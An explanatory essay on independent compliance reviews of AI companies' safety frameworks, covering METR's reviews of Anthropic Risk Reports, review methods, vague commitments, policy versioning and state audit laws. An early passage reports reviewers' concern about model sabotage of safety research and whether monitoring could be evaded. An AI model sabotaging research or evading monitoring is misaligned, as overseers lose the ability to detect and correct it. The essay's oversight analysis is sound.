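METR's adequacy reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how much a reviewer's judgement can depend on non-public material.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from the internal version of the August 2026 report. According to 春夏冬, they agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk.

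The internal version contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the redacted items. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review itself, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks.

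The reviewers reached a different view by reading a fuller version of a company document, without needing logs or model weights. The document is closest to the "internal reports" that Homewood and colleagues rate Low for confidentiality. Anthropic evidently considered parts of it too sensitive to publish, so the Low rating may be optimistic for reports about incidents. The document couldn't show whether someone trying to evade the monitoring would succeed, and the reviewers' main recommendations included an end-to-end test of this.

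In an earlier review of a February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. The error was small, but a reviewer who sees only the summary is unlikely to catch this sort of mistake.

Anthropic shared its private Risk Report and extensive other data with METR for work that METR reported on in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A compliance reviewer would care about this disagreement even if the risk was low, because a company's obligations often depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

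METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers outside the company could not check much of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. Before starting work, a compliance reviewer should ask for the same right, or readers may not know how much of the evidence is missing.

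## Which commitments are checked, and how often

Even with full access, a reviewer has to know which of the company's promises to check. Several of the choices Homewood and colleagues discuss affect the scope, although it is not one of their six questions. Somebody must go through the safety framework and decide which sentences count as commitments, and any sentence left off the list goes unchecked. If the company chooses a light-touch control framework, the reviewer tests only key commitments. Exempting a sensitive source of information can narrow the scope further. For example, a reviewer cannot check a promise to protect model weights without seeing some security records.

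The paper's most direct advice on scope is for companies to state in their frameworks what a compliance review will cover and how often it will happen. It would also help if the reviewer listed the commitments and the company published the list, so that readers could compare it with the framework and see what was missing.

### Three ways to assess compliance

The cheapest method is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it. The reviewer can use pass or fail, add a middle grade for partial compliance, or state a degree of confidence, though the last is uncommon. Outsiders can follow the results because each grade corresponds to a sentence in the published framework. But reviewers may interpret the same sentence differently. If a company has promised to seek outside feedback, one reviewer might accept an email to a friendly academic, while another might expect the company to consult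 several experts and give them time to reply. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, so a reviewer there would also have to decide whether to accept the officer's interpretation.

A control framework leaves less room for this kind of disagreement. The company, or a firm it hires, writes down objectives, which are the outcomes needed to keep each commitment. It then identifies existing controls or designs new ones, and puts them in place before the review. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and records any deviations.

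Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The reviewer answers yes or no to whether the company has implemented each of five controls:

- Two team members are designated safety-case monitors.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
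- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- The company reviews its threat model every quarter.
- Staff hold a check-in meeting on the safety case after each release.

The paper doesn't specify how many controls the reviewer should test at random, and the number matters a great deal. If one of the five controls is missing, a reviewer who tests two at random has a 40% chance of finding the gap, and testing four raises that to 80%. Random selection gives staff a reason to maintain all five, since they can't predict which ones the reviewer will pick. But with so few controls, most of them easy to check, it would be better to test them all and save sampling for individual records, such as the notes from check-in meetings.

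A yes-or-no answer can also require judgement. If a company held three of its four quarterly threat-model reviews in a year, it isn't obvious whether the answer should be yes. Five yeses also wouldn't prove that the safety case was accurate, because the two monitors might both miss a new way around the model's safeguards. The company can choose its own controls and may choose easy ones, so the reviewer should compare them with the original commitments before testing anything.

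Control frameworks are common in finance and technology, so companies can borrow existing standards. Staff also find a specific control easier to follow than a vague promise. But a framework is costly to build and may become too rigid as new dangers emerge.

The third method rates how mature the company's processes are. Homewood and colleagues adapt a five-level scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds:

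| Level | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Little or no forecasting |
| 2. Repeatable | Describes its process, forecasts on a regular cycle and makes some use of the results in management decisions |
| 3. Defined and managed | Follows a fully described process consistently, considers capabilities that might emerge unexpectedly, and uses forecasts fully in decisions on preparedness |
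| 4. Sustained | Regularly seeks outside feedback, has metrics for accuracy and updates forecasts when new information arrives |
| 5. Optimized | Consistently matches the best human forecasters, with accuracy scores that a reviewer can recalculate |

The company sets a target for each process, often level 3, and complies with the related commitment if it reaches the target. The target can be stricter than the framework itself. For example, a company that has promised only to forecast when its models will reach the thresholds keeps that promise by producing a forecast every quarter. But if managers use the results only occasionally, the company remains at level 2 and fails the review.

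Homewood and colleagues think maturity ratings go beyond compliance because they encourage a company to keep improving its processes between reviews. None of their three suggested approaches uses these ratings, which are expensive and may favour process changes when a single fix would do. A company could set its target at level 2 to match its promise, but the reviewer would then learn almost as much from a simple control that checks whether the company has produced each quarterly forecast.

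### Vague commitments

None of these methods helps much if the company has promised almost nothing. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could comply by consulting ten experts or none. A reviewer could turn this into a control requiring two consultations, but would then be testing a promise that Anthropic hadn't made.

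Such wording is common, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by researchers at SaferAI. They drew 65 weighted criteria from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. They scored 12 companies on each criterion and gave supporting quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting practices that at least one competitor already had.

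Most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry relax its standards together without any company breaking its framework. The researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better for helping a company manage its own risks than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

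The overall scores don't measure how easy each framework would be to review. A company with only three precise promises would score badly, but a reviewer could check all three in a week. The finding on discretionary language is more relevant, though it isn't entirely independent support for the compliance paper, since Malcolm Murray worked on both.

Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments, which specify what will trigger an action. For example, a company could promise that if a model scores above a certain level on a biology test, the company will consult two outside specialists before release. A reviewer could check the score, the dates and the correspondence.

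This works only if someone can tell whether the condition has been met. Anthropic promises a full external review of any Risk Report that covers "highly capable" models and is significantly redacted. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can declare a report significantly redacted without management's agreement. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether such conditions apply. A compliance reviewer could examine how Anthropic reached its judgement, but would struggle to show that the judgement was wrong.

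Precise wording also makes violations easier to prove, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. The SaferAI researchers note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Finding violations can lead a company to loosen its rules, as happened at Anthropic in 2024. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It said these lapses posed minimal risk, extended the testing interval to six months, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. The longer interval may have been sensible, since Anthropic argued that rushed tests were worse. But a company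 that loosens each rule it breaks can improve its compliance record without changing its behaviour. A reviewer should therefore report which rules the company has relaxed since the last review, alongside the violations.

### What Anthropic and G42 have promised

In Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to review whether the company followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review will not cover substantive outcomes.

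The review of Anthropic's "main" procedural commitments should cover promises such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and giving the board quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance. A reviewer can check both using a calendar and some documents. The review probably leaves out Anthropic's promise to keep its filters against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. That promise is substantive rather than procedural, but it is also part of Anthropic's own framework, so a compliance review in the paper's sense would include it. The word "main" could narrow Anthropic's review further, because the policy doesn't say which procedural commitments are the main ones.

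Other parts of the policy give a compliance reviewer little to enforce. Anthropic says the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments". If it misses one, the reviewer can check only whether it reported the miss in its Risk Reports, as it has promised to do.

The outside evaluators who assess Anthropic's risks may check some commitments that otherwise go unchecked. One is METR, and Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. But an evaluator looking for danger may have no reason to record a broken commitment that didn't create a danger.

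It is hard to tell whether the annual reviews are happening. Anthropic's page of policy updates, which ran to late May 2026, described the company's own 2024 review but listed no third-party one. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, because it committed to commissioning reviews and said nothing about publishing them. Homewood and colleagues report that G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had also committed to commissioning compliance reviews by 2025, but it is unclear whether it has completed one. Each company could clear this up by publishing the reviewer's name, the period covered and the overall result.

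### How often to review

A company that commissions reviews ad hoc can wait until it has the staff and money to do them properly, but it can also choose a favorable time, such as after a quiet year or an unusually successful launch. Fixed intervals prevent this selective timing and make results easier to compare over time, but they leave long gaps between reviews. If violations are spread evenly over a one-year review period, they occur on average six months before it ends. A review that takes another three months brings the average delay to nine months, by which time the model concerned may be obsolete.

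Event-based reviews can catch problems sooner, because the reviewer arrives while people still remember the launch or incident. A pre-release review could stop a violation before it affects the public. But a company that releases models often might need several reviews a year, and it would have an incentive to call a major release a minor update.

Even the paper's comprehensive approach calls for only one review every 12 months. The likely reason is cost, since that approach involves more specialists, more controls and more sensitive evidence than the others. A deep review also takes time. Brundage and colleagues expect even their second assurance level to take at least several months, so a company that wanted a new review every quarter would always have reviewers at work. Some controls also need to be tested over a long period. The quarterly threat-model review, for example, produces only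 four records a year.

A sensible compromise would be to review every commitment annually and, after each major release, briefly check only those that apply to releases. Anthropic already follows a similar schedule for its own risk analysis, publishing Risk Reports at regular intervals and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

Annual reviews have another complication when the framework changes during the year. A review of Anthropic covering August 2025 to July 2026 would meet six versions of its policy:

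| Version | In force during the period | Days | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 August to 23 February | 207 | Already in force when the period began |
| 3.0 | 24 February to 1 April | 37 | Complete rewrite, introducing Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April to 28 April | 27 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April to 25 May | 27 | New powers for the trust over external reviews |
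| 3.3 | 26 May to 7 July | 43 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July to 31 July | 24 | New rules on sharing and redacting Risk Reports |

The reviewer has to say which version of the policy applied to each event. Suppose Anthropic had shared the fully unredacted version of a finished Risk Report with only 250 employees. This would have broken the policy on 1 July, when the report had to go to all regular-clearance staff, but would have been allowed on 10 July under Version 3.4, which requires sharing it with only 200 employees.

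The change in February was much larger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks below acceptable levels. From Version 3.0 onwards, Anthropic separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Reviewers would therefore check a model launched in January against different commitments from one launched in March.

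Anthropic promised a review of "this policy", which leaves some doubt about whether earlier versions are included. A reviewer who applied only Version 3.4, apparently the latest, would cover 24 days of the year. One who applied all the 3.x versions would still miss the 207 days under Version 2.2, or 57% of the year. The contract should list every version in force during the year and tell the reviewer to judge each event by the version that applied that day. Anthropic's changelog makes this practical. But the SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and warned that outsiders struggle to interpret such changes without a log.

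### State audit laws

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 requires an annual compliance audit of developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect. Violations of the act can bring fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. New York also regulates frontier developers but does not require an equivalent audit.

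Summaries of the Illinois act differ on what the auditor must check. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, describes an audit of compliance with the developer's own safety framework. Such an audit would be very close to the review that Homewood and colleagues propose, except that the law would require it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, refer more generally to an audit of developers' compliance, which could also cover the act's other duties. The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours, and an auditor who checked only the framework might not notice a late report.

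According to Carahsoft, the auditor must also have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the results. The law requires more disclosure than any of the paper's three approaches. But the developer still hires the auditor, so the main conflict of interest remains.

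California has moved more slowly towards compulsory audits. Under its 2025 law, SB 53, a company can largely decide what its framework says but must then follow it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a reviewer can tell which rules applied when. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

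In 2026 California began preparing a market for AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Neither appears to require a company to hire an auditor. But if AB 1405's ban covers voluntary compliance reviews, a Big Four firm or METR might have to register before reviewing a Californian company.

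The new organisations' work may also differ from a compliance review. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, describes them as testing models before release, while the Transparency Coalition expects them to verify that companies follow the law on safety protocols. SB 53 obliges companies to follow their own frameworks, so this verification would include checking compliance with those frameworks, which a model test alone would not do.

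Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider the recommended law in early 2027.

Michael Chen, Kevin Wei, Sophie Williams and Marta Ziosi, who co-wrote the 2025 compliance paper, also worked on *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report about putting laws like SB 53 into practice. The report supports letting companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. This gives public officials a larger role than the 2025 paper did. Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which readers may want to consider when judging how much trust in companies it recommends.

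Singer and colleagues call on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as an important choice for the state. More detail would give auditors firmer commitments to check. California requires developers to report most incidents within 15 days, so an auditor could use a year's reports to choose which controls to test first.
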